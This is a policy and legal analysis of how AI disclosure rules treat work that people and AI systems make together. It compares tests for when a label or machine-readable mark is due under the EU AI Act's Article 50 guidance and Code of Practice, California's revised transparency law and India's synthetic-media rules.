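# Defining AI-generated content for disclosure rules when people and machines share the work

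## What must a disclosure rule decide when people and AI share the work?

AI disclosure rules require a person or company to reveal that an artificial intelligence system produced or altered a text, image, recording or video. Some are laws, such as the transparency duties of the European Union's AI Act, which have applied since August 2026. Others are policies that publishers, scientific journals and online platforms set themselves. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list impersonation, misinformation and fraud among the risks that disclosure should reduce. Fang, Wen and Lee point out that readers can also use disclosure to decide how much to trust a text, or whether to read it (*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, 2026).

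Any disclosure rule divides content into what needs a disclosure and what does not. Much of what people publish is blended work, meaning a text, image, recording or video to which both a person and an AI system contributed. One well-documented case is the book *Hypnocracy*, published under the name Jianwei Xun, which the Italian author Andrea Colamedici had invented. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) recounts that Colamedici later said the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude had generated some of the content, and that he had edited their passages and woven them into his own writing. He holds that nobody can clearly say who wrote what, but a disclosure rule must still put the book in one of the two categories.

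That alone is no reason to give up on drawing a line, since legislators often draw lines across continuous quantities such as speed. But the machine's part in a text, unlike speed, involves several quantities. Fang and colleagues distinguish four: whether the writer could have produced comparable work without AI, how much effort the writer put in, how deliberately the writer steered the system, and how directly its output went into the final text. These can vary independently. One writer might spend a week refining instructions and then paste in the result unchanged. Another might take a single idea from a chatbot and write every word alone, but have been unable to write the piece without that idea.

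### How people and machines mix their work

Five imaginary works cover most of the range:

- (A) An essay that a second-language writer wrote and an AI system corrected.
- (B) A news article that an AI system drafted from a reporter's notes and an editor fact-checked.
- (C) A protest photograph from which an AI tool removed a passer-by.
- (D) A song with human words and melody and an AI voice.
- (E) A novel that a person outlined, an AI system drafted and the same person heavily rewrote.

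In the essay (A), AI corrects human text, and correction has no natural stopping point. A writer who asks for natural English will probably get stiff but grammatical sentences changed along with errors such as missing articles. Germani and Spitale describe a research group that uses a model to restructure a paper's introduction and tighten its discussion, while the argument and evidence remain the researchers' own. Many people would call that editing too, although it goes well beyond correcting punctuation.

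In the news article (B), the roles are reversed, and a person revises what the machine writes. The finished text may not show what the person did. An editor who checks every fact and finds no mistakes leaves the same text as an editor who never opened the file.

In the case of the novel (E), a person and an AI take turns drafting, as seems to have happened with *Hypnocracy*. After a few rounds, a single sentence may express a human idea in AI wording that a person has since trimmed, so classifying each sentence as human or AI-written no longer makes sense.

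The song (D) is a composite. Its parts have separate origins and are each easy to classify, but it is hard to give the whole song a single description. Newsrooms routinely produce composites too. In another of Germani and Spitale's examples, journalists use AI to transcribe interviews, summarise background documents and suggest headlines, then choose, rewrite and check the material themselves. A label on the published article could refer to any of these steps.

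People may not notice the blend of human and AI work in the photograph (C), because manufacturers build AI processing into cameras and editing software. Google's Pixel 10 phone attaches provenance metadata to its pictures, which records how each file was made and edited, and with what tools. According to the media-standards body IPTC, every photo from the phone's camera carries the description "computational capture", and pictures that the owner alters with the phone's AI tools carry a different one. Google chose this over a division into "AI" and "not AI" because, it argues, people who see labels only on synthetic content wrongly assume that everything else is free of AI. Google's photo app shows "Edited with AI tools" when a feature such as Magic Eraser has created new pixels. It also has a notice for pictures that "may have been edited by AI tools", because some other companies' apps record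 an edit without recording whether AI performed it.

### Four separate choices

The writer of a disclosure rule must decide what triggers disclosure, who must disclose, whether the disclosure is meant for people or software, and how much detail it gives. Arguments about AI labels often fail to separate these questions. Germani and Spitale, for instance, accept hidden signals as a way to catch bot networks and spam, but object to turning them into a visible "AI-generated" tag on an individual work. Their objection concerns audience and detail, so someone could share it and still want disclosure required in a very broad range of cases.

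The trigger is the hardest of the four, and the five tests below are rival answers to it.

The duty to disclose can fall on an AI system's provider or its deployer. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system professionally and is responsible for that use. Providers can act at scale, but they do not know what happens to the output afterwards. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that the company's watermark cannot distinguish text that its model Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

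Deployers know much more but have less reason to disclose it. Fang and colleagues gave each of 727 US participants one imagined case, from either the reader's or the writer's side, and asked whether disclosure was necessary. When the writer in the case gave the AI little direction, participants on the writer's side had about 80% lower odds of saying yes than those on the reader's side. When the writer steered the AI closely, the same statistical model shows almost no difference between the two groups. The gap is therefore widest where readers most want disclosure. The cases were hypothetical, and a real writer with a reputation at stake may be even more reluctant to disclose.

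The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, makes providers responsible for the signals meant for software and deployers responsible for the notices meant for people. A platform that only distributes someone else's content is neither a provider nor a deployer of the system that made it.

Those signals and notices need different names. A label is a disclosure that a reader, viewer or listener can perceive without a tool. A mark is a machine-readable sign of AI origin that software can detect. Provenance metadata can serve as a mark, as can a watermark, which is embedded in the content itself, for example in the statistical pattern of its words or pixels. A mark may be present where no label is required, and even where no mark is. For example, Anthropic's watermark attaches to translations because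 Claude chooses every word, although the Commission's guidelines treat AI translation as a minor alteration that needs no marking. The writer of the essay (A) could not be sure whether proofreading would trigger detection. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that it may be enough to do so, while Anthropic says that a few corrections may be too little to register.

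A rule must decide how much detail a label gives. A bare "AI-generated" describes the corrected essay the same way as a text that a chatbot wrote from a one-line prompt. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, criticises generic labels for hiding such differences. The usual remedy is a scale. W3C's *AI Content Disclosure Community Group*, a volunteer group that the web-standards body hosts but does not endorse, is discussing degrees that run from entirely human-authored to automatic with no human oversight. *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (Goumiri, Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes six levels, from 0 for no AI to 5 for full AI, modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

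A scale makes each boundary matter less but adds more of them. On the REAL scale, the essay (A) is at Level 1 if its writer ran a grammar checker such as Grammarly. It is at Level 3 if the writer asked a language model to edit some paragraphs lightly for grammar, clarity and conciseness, even though the two corrected essays might hardly differ. The novel (E) could count as Level 4, where the AI's part equals a human co-author's, or as Level 5, which covers whole documents copied from a model "regardless of subsequent human editing".

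A disclosure rule must also decide whether to describe a composite work as a whole or part by part. Goumiri and colleagues rate a work by the highest level in any medium, so a video game with human code, human artwork and AI music gets the music's Level 4. The voice alone could likewise determine the rating of the song (D). Weekly (2026), who proposed the W3C group, would instead attach a value to each element of a web page, so that a human-written article and an AI-generated sidebar are described separately. The scheme also has a tag for the whole page, and Search Engine Journal reports that one of its values is "mixed". That value is accurate, but a reader who sees only the page's tag does not learn which parts the machine wrote.

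### Five tests for when disclosure is due

The any-use test requires disclosure whenever anyone used AI at all in making the work. It is easy to state because nobody has to judge how much AI was used. But it requires a definition of AI, and people disagree about whether even spellcheckers count. Goumiri and colleagues place spell-check at Level 1, above "No AI", while ordinary spellcheckers fall in the "AI-untouched" level of the five-point scale in *We need to be able to talk about AI use*. The larger weakness is that the label would end up nearly everywhere. Goumiri and colleagues cite an industry estimate that up to 74% of new web pages contain some AI-generated content, and a notice on most pages does little to help readers tell them apart.

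The share test requires disclosure when the machine's part exceeds a set proportion of the work. A numerical threshold looks predictable and would exempt the lightly corrected essay, but it is hard to decide what to count. Measured by words, the novel (E) may be almost all machine-made in its first draft and mostly human in its last. In the song (D), AI did all of the singing and none of the composing. Quantity also does not measure importance, since one inserted "not" can reverse an article's meaning. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) describes sessions in which ten designers and specialists in human-computer interaction devised 69 ways to show readers the ratio of human to AI work in news production. Someone would have to supply that ratio for any such display.

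The substantial-change test requires disclosure when AI changed the meaning, style or substance of a work rather than just correcting or formatting it. This is close to the everyday distinction between helping and writing, and EU law uses a version of it. Two honest people can still apply the test differently. When a second-language writer uses AI to make their phrasing more idiomatic, the edit is the correction they wanted but also a change of style.

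The false-appearance test requires disclosure when the audience would otherwise take the content for something it is not. It targets deception and exempts obvious fantasy. The answer also depends on context. Removing a passer-by from the protest photograph (C) may not matter if they were walking a dog, but it matters a good deal if they were a police officer or the only counter-protester. The test is harder to apply to prose, because readers differ on whether a reporter's name on an accurate article implies that the reporter wrote the sentences.

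Finally, the human-responsibility test removes the duty to disclose when a person has reviewed the substance and takes responsibility for the publication. It only grants an exemption, so it must be combined with one of the other tests. It gives the public someone to hold to account, and it suits newsrooms, where editors review copy anyway. But readers don't learn how the text was produced, and a publisher can claim the exemption after a cursory review. The test also works poorly for other media. A producer may take full responsibility for the song (D), but listeners will still believe they are hearing a human singer.

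The choice of test therefore changes the outcome for the same work. The article (B) needs a disclosure under the any-use and substantial-change tests, but it is exempt if the rule includes the human-responsibility test, because an editor checked it. The photograph (C) needs a disclosure under the any-use test, probably doesn't need one under a share test based on pixels, and may or may not need one under the false-appearance test.

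### Why compare content with diamonds, meat and milk?

Regulators have already dealt with disputes over what sellers may call laboratory-grown diamonds, cultured and plant-based meat, and plant-based dairy substitutes. Two features of those disputes recur with AI. First, buyers often cannot see the origin and have to rely on the seller. Shoppers cannot tell a laboratory-grown diamond from a mined one by eye, and Germani and Spitale report that even seasoned critics, with one exception, missed the AI's part in *Hypnocracy*. Second, rival producers care about the name because it affects what they can charge, so arguments about informing customers are usually also about market share.

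The product disputes also supply two legal tools that could be applied to content. A reserved name, such as "milk", is one that the law allows only for products of a stated origin or composition. A law could similarly reserve "human-written" for texts that meet some standard. A qualifier is a word added to a product name to disclose origin, such as "laboratory-grown" before "diamond". A law could similarly require "AI-assisted" before "novel".

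The comparison is weaker in two respects, because content is speech and has authors. Requiring a dairy company to change a carton regulates a commercial description, whereas requiring an essayist to add a notice puts words into the essayist's own statement. Partly for this reason, the Commission's guidelines allow lighter disclosure for evidently artistic and satirical works. Authorship also raises questions of credit that do not arise for milk. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) explains that copyright can protect AI output only where a human author determined sufficient expressive elements, which can include creative modifications but not the mere provision of prompts. Because that test concerns what the person contributed and disclosure concerns what the machine did, the novelist (E) might well hold a copyright in the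 rewritten text and still owe readers a disclosure about the same pages.

The other weak point is measurement. A diamond grew either in the ground or in a laboratory, so the seller has a plain fact to disclose. Dairy comes closer to blended work, because manufacturers do mix milk with other ingredients. But a manufacturer who mixes cow's milk with oat drink can record the proportions by volume, and an inspector can check them. The novel (E) has no such figure. The finished text does not show how it was written, and the drafts that do may exist only on the novelist's computer.

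## Where does EU law separate editing from generation?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act separates editing from generation in two places. Its second paragraph requires providers to mark what their systems generate or alter. Its fourth paragraph requires deployers to label deepfakes and published text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Because each duty has its own exceptions, a work can need a mark but no label. On one reading of the rules, the reverse is also possible.

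Most of the detail is in guidelines whose content the European Commission (2026) approved on 20 July 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. Still, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use them as their main reference.

### What providers must mark

The marking duty does not depend on how much of a text AI wrote. In point 59 of the guidelines, the European Commission explains that text mixing human and machine writing counts as synthetic if the AI did more than standard editing. Two paragraphs that a chatbot wrote for a forty-page report need a mark, just as a report it wrote alone would. Proportions appear only as an option in the Commission's Code of Practice, under which a provider's detection tool may report how much of a file the provider's system made.

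Paragraph 2 relies instead on a form of the substantial-change test. It exempts standard editing, which the European Commission describes as preparing existing content for publication through small changes to grammar, readability, quality or format, without generating anything new. Editing stops being standard once it materially affects the content's "meaning, style or intent". Paragraph 2 also exempts output that does not substantially alter what the user supplied, and the same three criteria apply there, case by case. (A further exception covers systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.)

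Under point 92, the exceptions apply to each output, not to the whole system. A provider therefore does not have to mark a text that its chatbot has only proofread, even if the chatbot can also write entire essays. This is awkward for the provider, because its software would have to distinguish corrections from rewrites as it produces the text, and marking everything is easier. The exceptions remove the duty to mark output but do not prohibit marking it, so Anthropic's watermark on translations is lawful.

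The Commission illustrates the line with two lists of examples, from which this table draws.

| Medium | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Spelling and grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing, translation, transcription of conversations | Summaries, and rewriting that goes beyond grammar and minor polishing |
| Images | Small crops and colour corrections, removal of dust spots and red-eye, blurred faces, deleted backgrounds, colour added to a black-and-white picture | People or objects removed, replaced or inserted so that the meaning changes; replaced faces; altered body shape or skin colour |
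| Audio and video | Noise reduction, limited stabilisation, small changes of playback speed, a synthetic voice through which a disabled person communicates | Realistic speech in a particular person's voice, realistic video of events that never happened |

Single words, image captions and computer code fall outside the marking duty altogether.

Many of these pairs are easy to accept, but the treatment of style is unclear. Stylistic polishing is exempt only if it does not change the style, which is close to a contradiction. The definition and the examples also differ slightly. Under point 90, an edit falls outside the exception if it materially changes meaning, style *or* intent, whereas the listed example of rewriting that needs a mark changes "style, structure *and* meaning". If a system turns stiff English into fluent English and leaves every claim intact, the definition seems to require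 a mark, but the example leaves room to argue that none is needed.

Translation is an even odder inclusion on the exempt list, because it replaces every word and can hardly avoid changing the style. Exempting it makes sense only if meaning counts for more than style. That position is reasonable, since a translator tries to keep everything in the original, whereas someone who summarises has to leave things out and can mislead by omission even if each sentence is true. But if preserving the meaning is enough to exempt a translation, it is hard to see why it should not be enough to exempt a fluent rewrite in the same language.

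Among its image examples, the Commission lists colouring an old photograph as exempt, even though the software has to guess the colour of a coat or a flag and a historian might care about the guess. It does require a mark for colour changes extreme enough to alter the message.

### When deployers must label images, audio and video

For deployers, the amount of editing matters less than what the audience will believe. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, things, places or events and that a person would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. The European Commission breaks this false-appearance test into parts in point 113.

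The resemblance must be appreciable but need not be exact. "Existing" covers anything that could plausibly exist, so a photorealistic portrait of an invented person can be a deepfake, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower cannot. The content must also falsely appear either authentic, which concerns where it came from and how it was made, or truthful, which concerns the facts it represents. The Commission lists a synthetic video of a chief executive congratulating staff on the year's results as a deepfake, even though the results may be accurate.

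The deployer does not have to intend to deceive anyone. It must consider the people likely to see the content, including children and others who are easier to mislead, rather than an average viewer. It does not have to anticipate every later repost by strangers.

Point 116 then excludes minor manipulation from the definition. This means edits to insignificant details that hardly affect whether a viewer finds the content authentic or truthful, such as noise reduction, lighting adjustments and, in the Commission's example, the removal of a passer-by. Whether an edit is exempt depends on the setting. Replacing the background of a product photograph for aesthetic reasons is probably harmless in an advertisement, but substantial edits to the background of a news photograph may not be harmless if they go beyond standard editorial practice.

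The other examples also depend on whether AI generated or altered the part that the audience relies on. A film can show real actors in an AI-generated ancient city without creating a deepfake, because cinema audiences expect sets and effects. An advertiser can place a real car in an AI-generated landscape if the advertisement does not mislead buyers about the car, but the picture becomes a deepfake if AI makes the car look better than it is. A science presenter can walk in front of an AI-altered animation of retreating glaciers, although false depictions of places in a documentary probably do need a label.

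That makes the test fairly coherent, but the deployer cannot apply it by looking at the file alone, because the same edited picture might be decoration in a brochure and evidence in a newspaper.

Under the lighter regime for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, deployers must still disclose a deepfake, but in a way that does not spoil the work. The genre must be obvious to the audience, and the ordinary labelling rules apply to a deepfake that is both creative and informative. Review by an editor does not remove the duty to label a deepfake, because that exception covers only text.

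### When deployers must label text

The labelling duty for text covers only text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission counts text as published if a fairly large, indefinite number of people can read it, which excludes internal company documents and text shared in small private groups. It interprets public interest broadly, to include politics, public health, the environment, consumer safety, and economic, scientific or cultural developments that people may want to debate. A lifestyle article about diets and disease qualifies, as does a listed company's report to investors. Fantasy novels do not qualify, nor do product descriptions that make no claims about matters such as health or sustainability.

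Within that area, almost any use of AI triggers the disclosure rule. Paragraph 4 covers text that AI "generated or manipulated" and lacks paragraph 2's exception for standard editing. The Commission's guidelines offer something similar for deepfakes, in their point on minor manipulation, but have no equivalent for text. The human-responsibility test exempts most professionally published text from labelling.

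Points 133 to 138 set two conditions for this exemption. First, the text must have undergone human review or editorial control. Human review means someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement has deliberately examined the substance, including at least a fact-check. Editorial control means a responsible editor has used the power to approve, change or reject the substance. Spell-checks, automated reviews and quick approvals by someone who has not engaged with the content do not qualify. Second, a person or organisation must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the public should be able to find out easily who that is and how to contact them.

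The exemption lapses if an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. For example, a publisher could fact-check an AI-drafted article, lawfully omit the label, and then lose the exemption because an automated tool rewrote two paragraphs to fit the page.

Under these rules, editorial review can matter more than how much of a text AI wrote. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI summary of a human-written newspaper article about a town council's decision needs a label if no editor has reviewed it, while an article written entirely by AI needs none if an editor has checked it properly. The Code softens this result a little by allowing deployers, where appropriate, to label only the AI-made part of a page.

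Translation poses a more serious difficulty. A translation needs no mark, but the Commission's examples of text exempt from labelling because of human review include an AI-supported translation of a human-written article. The review would be unnecessary if translation did not count as generation or manipulation. This suggests that an unreviewed translation of a public-interest article needs a label.

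The two positions can be reconciled, because the exemption from marking belongs to paragraph 2 and paragraph 4 has no equivalent exemption. Strangely, though, a newspaper that automatically translates its approved articles for a foreign edition may have to tell readers that AI was involved, while the provider of the translation system has no duty to make the same text detectable. The example could also be read more narrowly, as confirming only that a reviewed translation needs no disclosure. The Commission could remove the doubt by adding a sentence about unreviewed translations.

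One of the Commission's examples is an AI-generated, self-published book on climate change, sold through an online shop. It needs a label because no competent person has reviewed it, whereas a newspaper article that has passed editorial control does not. Since the requirement depends on review and not on self-publishing, a climate scientist who checked every claim in such a book and took responsibility for it could presumably omit the label. A newspaper can cite its existing procedures and professional standards, which the Commission accepts as evidence, but it is less clear what an author without formal credentials would have to show to count as competent.

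The exemption also conflicts somewhat with the label's purpose. According to the European Commission's Code, disclosure is meant to tell people that content has an artificial origin, not how trustworthy it is. Fact-checking makes an article more trustworthy but does not change where its sentences came from. If only origin mattered, a reviewed AI article would need the same label as an unreviewed one. The exemption is easier to defend if unreviewed machine text poses a particular risk that an accountable editor reduces.

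### What the Code of Practice says about mixed work

The European Commission's Code went through two drafts before its final version, and the treatment of mixed work changed each time. The Commission opened the drafting process in September 2025, and six independent experts led it. The first draft asked deployers to classify content as either fully AI-generated or AI-assisted or AI-manipulated. Fully AI-generated content had no human-authored element. The second class included human text that AI had rewritten or summarised, faces and voices that AI had replaced, and human work with AI additions.

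The second draft dropped this taxonomy. The European Commission described the new version as simpler, more flexible and more "practice-oriented". Problems with the classes may also help explain the change. Adding one human sentence to a machine-written text moved it out of the fully generated class and into the same class as a human text with one paragraph added by AI. Paragraph 4 of the Act requires a deployer to disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content, but doesn't require this classification. Under the first draft, a publisher could have disclosed AI use honestly and still chosen the wrong class.

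The final Code, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, keeps the distinction as an option. The main element of a visual label is the capital letters "AI", or the equivalent in another language where national law requires it. The Commission encourages deployers to also state whether AI generated or modified the content, and what it changed, such as a face. For text, the label can go above the article, near the headline or in the publication details at the beginning.

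Deployers can also use a free EU icon, which comes in three variants. PayTechLaw's *EU AI Act New AI Transparency Icons Explained* sets out when each applies:

- The basic icon signals that AI was involved, and deployers can combine it with their own wording.
- The "fully AI-generated" icon is for content with no human-created elements and no human editorial control, apart from prompting.
- The "partially AI-modified" icon is for human-made content that already existed before AI altered it.

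The set has specific icons for machine changes to human work but none for human changes to machine work. If an illustrator repaints a realistic AI-generated picture by hand, the picture is no longer free of human-created elements, but it did not begin as human-made content either. Only the basic icon fits, and it does not show who did what.

CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that people in the Commission's user tests recognised the basic icon more readily when it appeared with a word such as "modified". Using an icon does not by itself prove that a deployer has complied with the law.

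### The five works under both duties

The table gives the likely result for each work, assuming professional use, since private users have no labelling duty.

| Work | Provider's mark | Deployer's label |
|---|---|---|
| Essay (A) | Not needed for correction, but needed if the AI materially changes style or meaning | None, if a competent person has reviewed the substance and takes responsibility |
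| News article (B) | Needed on the AI draft | None, if the editor's review was substantive and came after the last substantive AI change |
| Photograph (C) | Needed if the removal changes the meaning | Needed if the removal misleads viewers about the protest |
| Song (D) | Needed on the AI voice | Probably needed, in the lighter form for artistic works |
| Novel (E) | Needed on the AI drafts | None |

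For the essay (A), it is simple to decide whether readers need a label but harder to tell whether the software must mark the text. If the writer asked only for grammar corrections, no mark is required. If the system also made the prose more idiomatic, the answer depends on the unclear rule about style. A label may be required only if the essay informs the public about a matter of public interest. Even then, a writer who knows the subject can probably act as the reviewer, since the European Commission allows a single natural person to review a text and a natural person to hold editorial responsibility. It would be prudent to run the correction before the final read-through.

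For the news article (B), the provider must mark the draft, but the newspaper may publish the checked article without a label. A reader who runs the published text through a detection tool might therefore discover an AI origin that the newspaper did not mention, although both companies followed the law. Some readers will see this as concealment. The newspaper's legal risk depends on how thoroughly the editor checked the article, because a check for grammar alone would not qualify for the exemption.

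The photograph (C) is difficult because the provider of the editing tool must decide whether to mark the image without knowing who the passer-by was or what the picture is for. A cautious provider will mark every removal. The European Commission's Code encourages providers to record the type of edit and gives object removal as an example. A picture editor would find that record more useful than a mark showing only that AI was used.

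The deployer does know the context. If a tourist office uses the photograph to show a lively square, removing a passer-by is the sort of minor edit that point 116 exempts. In a news report, removing the only counter-protester would make the crowd look more united than it was, so the newspaper would need to label the picture even if an editor had approved it. Removing an ordinary pedestrian from the same news photograph falls between these cases, and whether it needs a label would probably depend on standard editorial practice.

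The provider's duty still applies to the song (D), even though humans wrote the words and melody, because mixed content counts as synthetic. Whether the producer must label it depends on how listeners perceive the voice. According to the Commission, a deepfake can imitate a person's voice or performance, and the person may be invented. The song is probably a deepfake if listeners would believe they are hearing a human singer, but probably not if the performer is openly a virtual character. Under the guidelines, the same applies to AI voices of fictional characters in audiobooks and games, as long as nobody is misled about who is speaking.

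Since a song is evidently an artistic work, the producer can choose a disclosure that does not interrupt it. The spoken notice that the Code prescribes at the start of ordinary audio deepfakes would be hard to fit with this approach. A music video could show the words "voices generated with" before the basic icon, as in an example from the law firm Philip Lee. This wording would also tell the audience which part is synthetic.

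Under paragraph 4, the novel (E) needs no label because ordinary fiction does not inform the public on matters of public interest. This would be true even if AI had written the whole book and nobody had revised it. Heavy rewriting would matter only if the text were meant to inform the public on such matters. To avoid a label, an author who drafted a book about vaccines in the same way would need to show a competent review of the substance, and merely improving the sentences would not be enough. The answer is less certain for a novel that argues for a political cause, because the Commission's definition of informing the public includes communicating opinions.

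### Application and enforcement

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to begin marking their output. Jarovsky (2026) noted the end of that grace period on the day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Deployers had no such transition, but they do not have to label deepfakes made before 2 August. For text, the rule depends on the date of publication, so an article that AI generated in July needs a label if a deployer publishes it in September, unless the review exemption applies.

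The European Commission approved the content of the guidelines in July but postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The Commission intends to revise them in light of practical experience, enforcement and court rulings.

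By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories to the Code, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed the section for providers, and 219 the section for deployers. The deployers include many advertising and communications agencies, and the recognisable news outlets among them are mostly Lithuanian and Greek. Publishers may see little reason to sign because the review exemption already spares them most labels on text.

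Signing the Code has some practical value. Authorities will concentrate on whether signatories keep their commitments, and may reduce a fine for those that do. The European Commission expects companies that have not signed to show by other means that they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. These companies may also receive more requests for information.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, while the Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies.

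Poland's AI office, which began work on 28 October, was the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The office can inspect companies, order them to correct violations or stop using a system, and impose fines. The same report notes that common EU standards for marking are still unfinished. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained* notes that providers will rely on their own tests to show that their marks work until accepted benchmarks exist.

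## What lines have California, India, China and South Korea drawn?

None of these four laws uses the share test. They differ most clearly over text, which China and South Korea include but California and India leave out. A news article or novel written with AI therefore needs no disclosure under California's or India's law, however little a person contributed. The laws also assign duties differently. California puts them mainly on the companies that build AI systems, India on online services, South Korea on businesses that offer AI products, and China on providers, platforms and anyone who posts the content.

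### California: a mark for everything beyond a list of small edits

The *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) mentions text in its definition of generative AI, but its disclosure duties cover only images, video and audio. The law firm Morgan Lewis confirms in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) that AI-written text falls outside those duties. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed the Act's start from January to 2 August 2026. A further amendment, SB 1000, rewrote much of the Act with immediate effect on 30 September 2026.

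During those eight weeks, providers with more than a million monthly users had to offer users an optional label, which the Act called a "manifest" disclosure. They also had to put a mark, or "latent" disclosure, in the content whether or not the user wanted one. The mark had to include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier.

The original wording was unclear about edited content. The optional label applied to anything the system had "created or altered", but the compulsory mark applied to AI-generated content that the system had "created". If someone used an AI tool to remove the passer-by from the protest photograph (C), the provider had to offer a label but could argue that the mark was not required, because a camera had created the picture. This argument was weak, since the same provision required the mark to name the system that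 "created or altered" the content.

SB 1000 removes the doubt. In the text of the bill that CalMatters (2026) publishes, a provider must mark whatever its system "created or altered, except by minor modification", as far as this is technically feasible, and the mark must state whether the system created the content or altered it. Minor modifications are a closed list:

- changes to brightness, contrast or colour
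- sharpening and saturation
- resizing, scaling and cropping
- conversion to another file format
- removal of noise, including background noise in audio

Such a list is easy to build into software, because a program can identify the operation it is performing without interpreting the picture. But it produces some odd results. Cropping the only counter-protester out of the photograph counts as minor even though it changes the story, while erasing a stray pedestrian from the middle of the frame requires a mark even though the story stays the same. The EU's criteria, which are based on meaning, would tend to give the opposite results. Colour edits are also awkward, because using an AI tool to change the colours of a protester's flag is arguably only "a change to color".

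SB 1000 also abolished the optional label. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that visible labels make labelled content look suspect and unlabelled content look authentic, whether or not either impression is correct. His reasons appear in *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Google makes much the same argument about its Pixel photographs. A user who wanted to deceive people could also decline the optional label. Yet the committee's summary describes the state's plan as labelling AI content "fake" and much real content "real", and displaying both labels online, which is about as binary as the labels Becker criticised.

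The amended Act applies to many more companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) that the Act no longer has a million-user threshold, so even a small provider must comply if the public in California can use its system. Television, streaming and film services have lost their exemption, which now covers only video games without user-generated content. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology for disabled people are exempt until 2029. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of a violation counts as a separate one.

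Without the optional label, Californians will depend largely on platforms to show them what a mark contains. From 1 January 2027, social networks, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users must check the content they distribute for provenance metadata. AB 2713, which became law on the same day as SB 1000, revised these duties before they took effect. Under the text at CalMatters (2026), platforms must indicate in their interface whether the metadata identifies content as "generated or substantially altered" by AI or as captured by a camera. They must also let users inspect the metadata and must not knowingly remove it. They can ignore metadata that does not follow widely adopted standards, and they do not have to guess the origin of a file that has none.

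The Act does not define "substantially altered", and the phrase may be narrower than the rule for providers. If so, the platform would not have to tell users about the mark on the photograph with the erased pedestrian, although a user who opened the full record could still find it.

Last, camera makers must embed marks by default, as far as this is feasible, in devices first produced for sale in California from 2028. They must also let users include the manufacturer's name, the device and the time of capture. A picture's record could then start with the camera and continue with an AI edit, which would describe the photograph (C) better than the label "AI" alone.

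*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), a statement from Senator Josh Becker's office, quotes the chairs of the group that drafted the EU Code's marking rules as calling those rules "aligned" with California's Act. Both take the same general approach of marks and free checking tools, but the two laws differ on text and in their tests for which edits matter.

### India: content that passes for a real person or event

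India first proposed a much broader definition than it adopted. In October 2025, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released a draft, *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), that treated information as synthetic if someone had used a computer to create or alter it so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". The draft was not limited to AI or to particular media and had no exception for editing, so read literally, it could have covered a spell-checked business letter.

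The draft also required services that offered tools for making synthetic content to cover at least a tenth of a picture's surface with the label. For audio, the notice had to come in the first tenth of the running time, which is the first 18 seconds of a three-minute song. The draft did not make clear whether the notice had to fill that time.

The final rules, in force since 20 February 2026, cover only audio, images and video. The content must appear real, authentic or true and depict a person or event in a way that people would probably find "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". This false-appearance test is narrower in one respect than the EU's, which also covers objects and places. A realistic AI picture of an empty hotel room that does not exist would probably fall outside the rules, because it shows no person and, on most readings, no event.

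Three exclusions narrow the definition further. Nishith Desai Associates' *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026) sets them out with examples from the ministry's published answers to common questions:

- Routine or good-faith editing, such as brightening a photograph or transcribing an interview.
- Good-faith preparation of documents, presentations and teaching materials, as long as nobody produces a false record. A forged certificate does not qualify.
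- Improvements to accessibility, clarity or translation that leave the material part of the content alone, such as subtitles or audio description.

India's editing exclusion adds a substantial-change test to the false-appearance test. ThePrint (2026) quotes the ministry's explanation that an edit must not materially distort the "substance, context or meaning" of the original. That list omits style, so India avoids the EU's difficulty with stylistic polishing. The words "good faith" create a different problem, because a platform can't see an editor's motives by inspecting the edited photograph.

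India's final rules dropped the ten per cent requirement. Labels must now be prominent, but services choose the size and format. Nanda (2026), in *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, calls this a significant improvement because the fixed size had little connection with the rule's purpose. Nishith Desai Associates, a law firm that commented on the draft, believes the final text includes several suggestions from the consultation. Objections raised there are therefore the likely reason for the change, but neither the firm nor Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026), which also reports the change, cites an explanation from the ministry.

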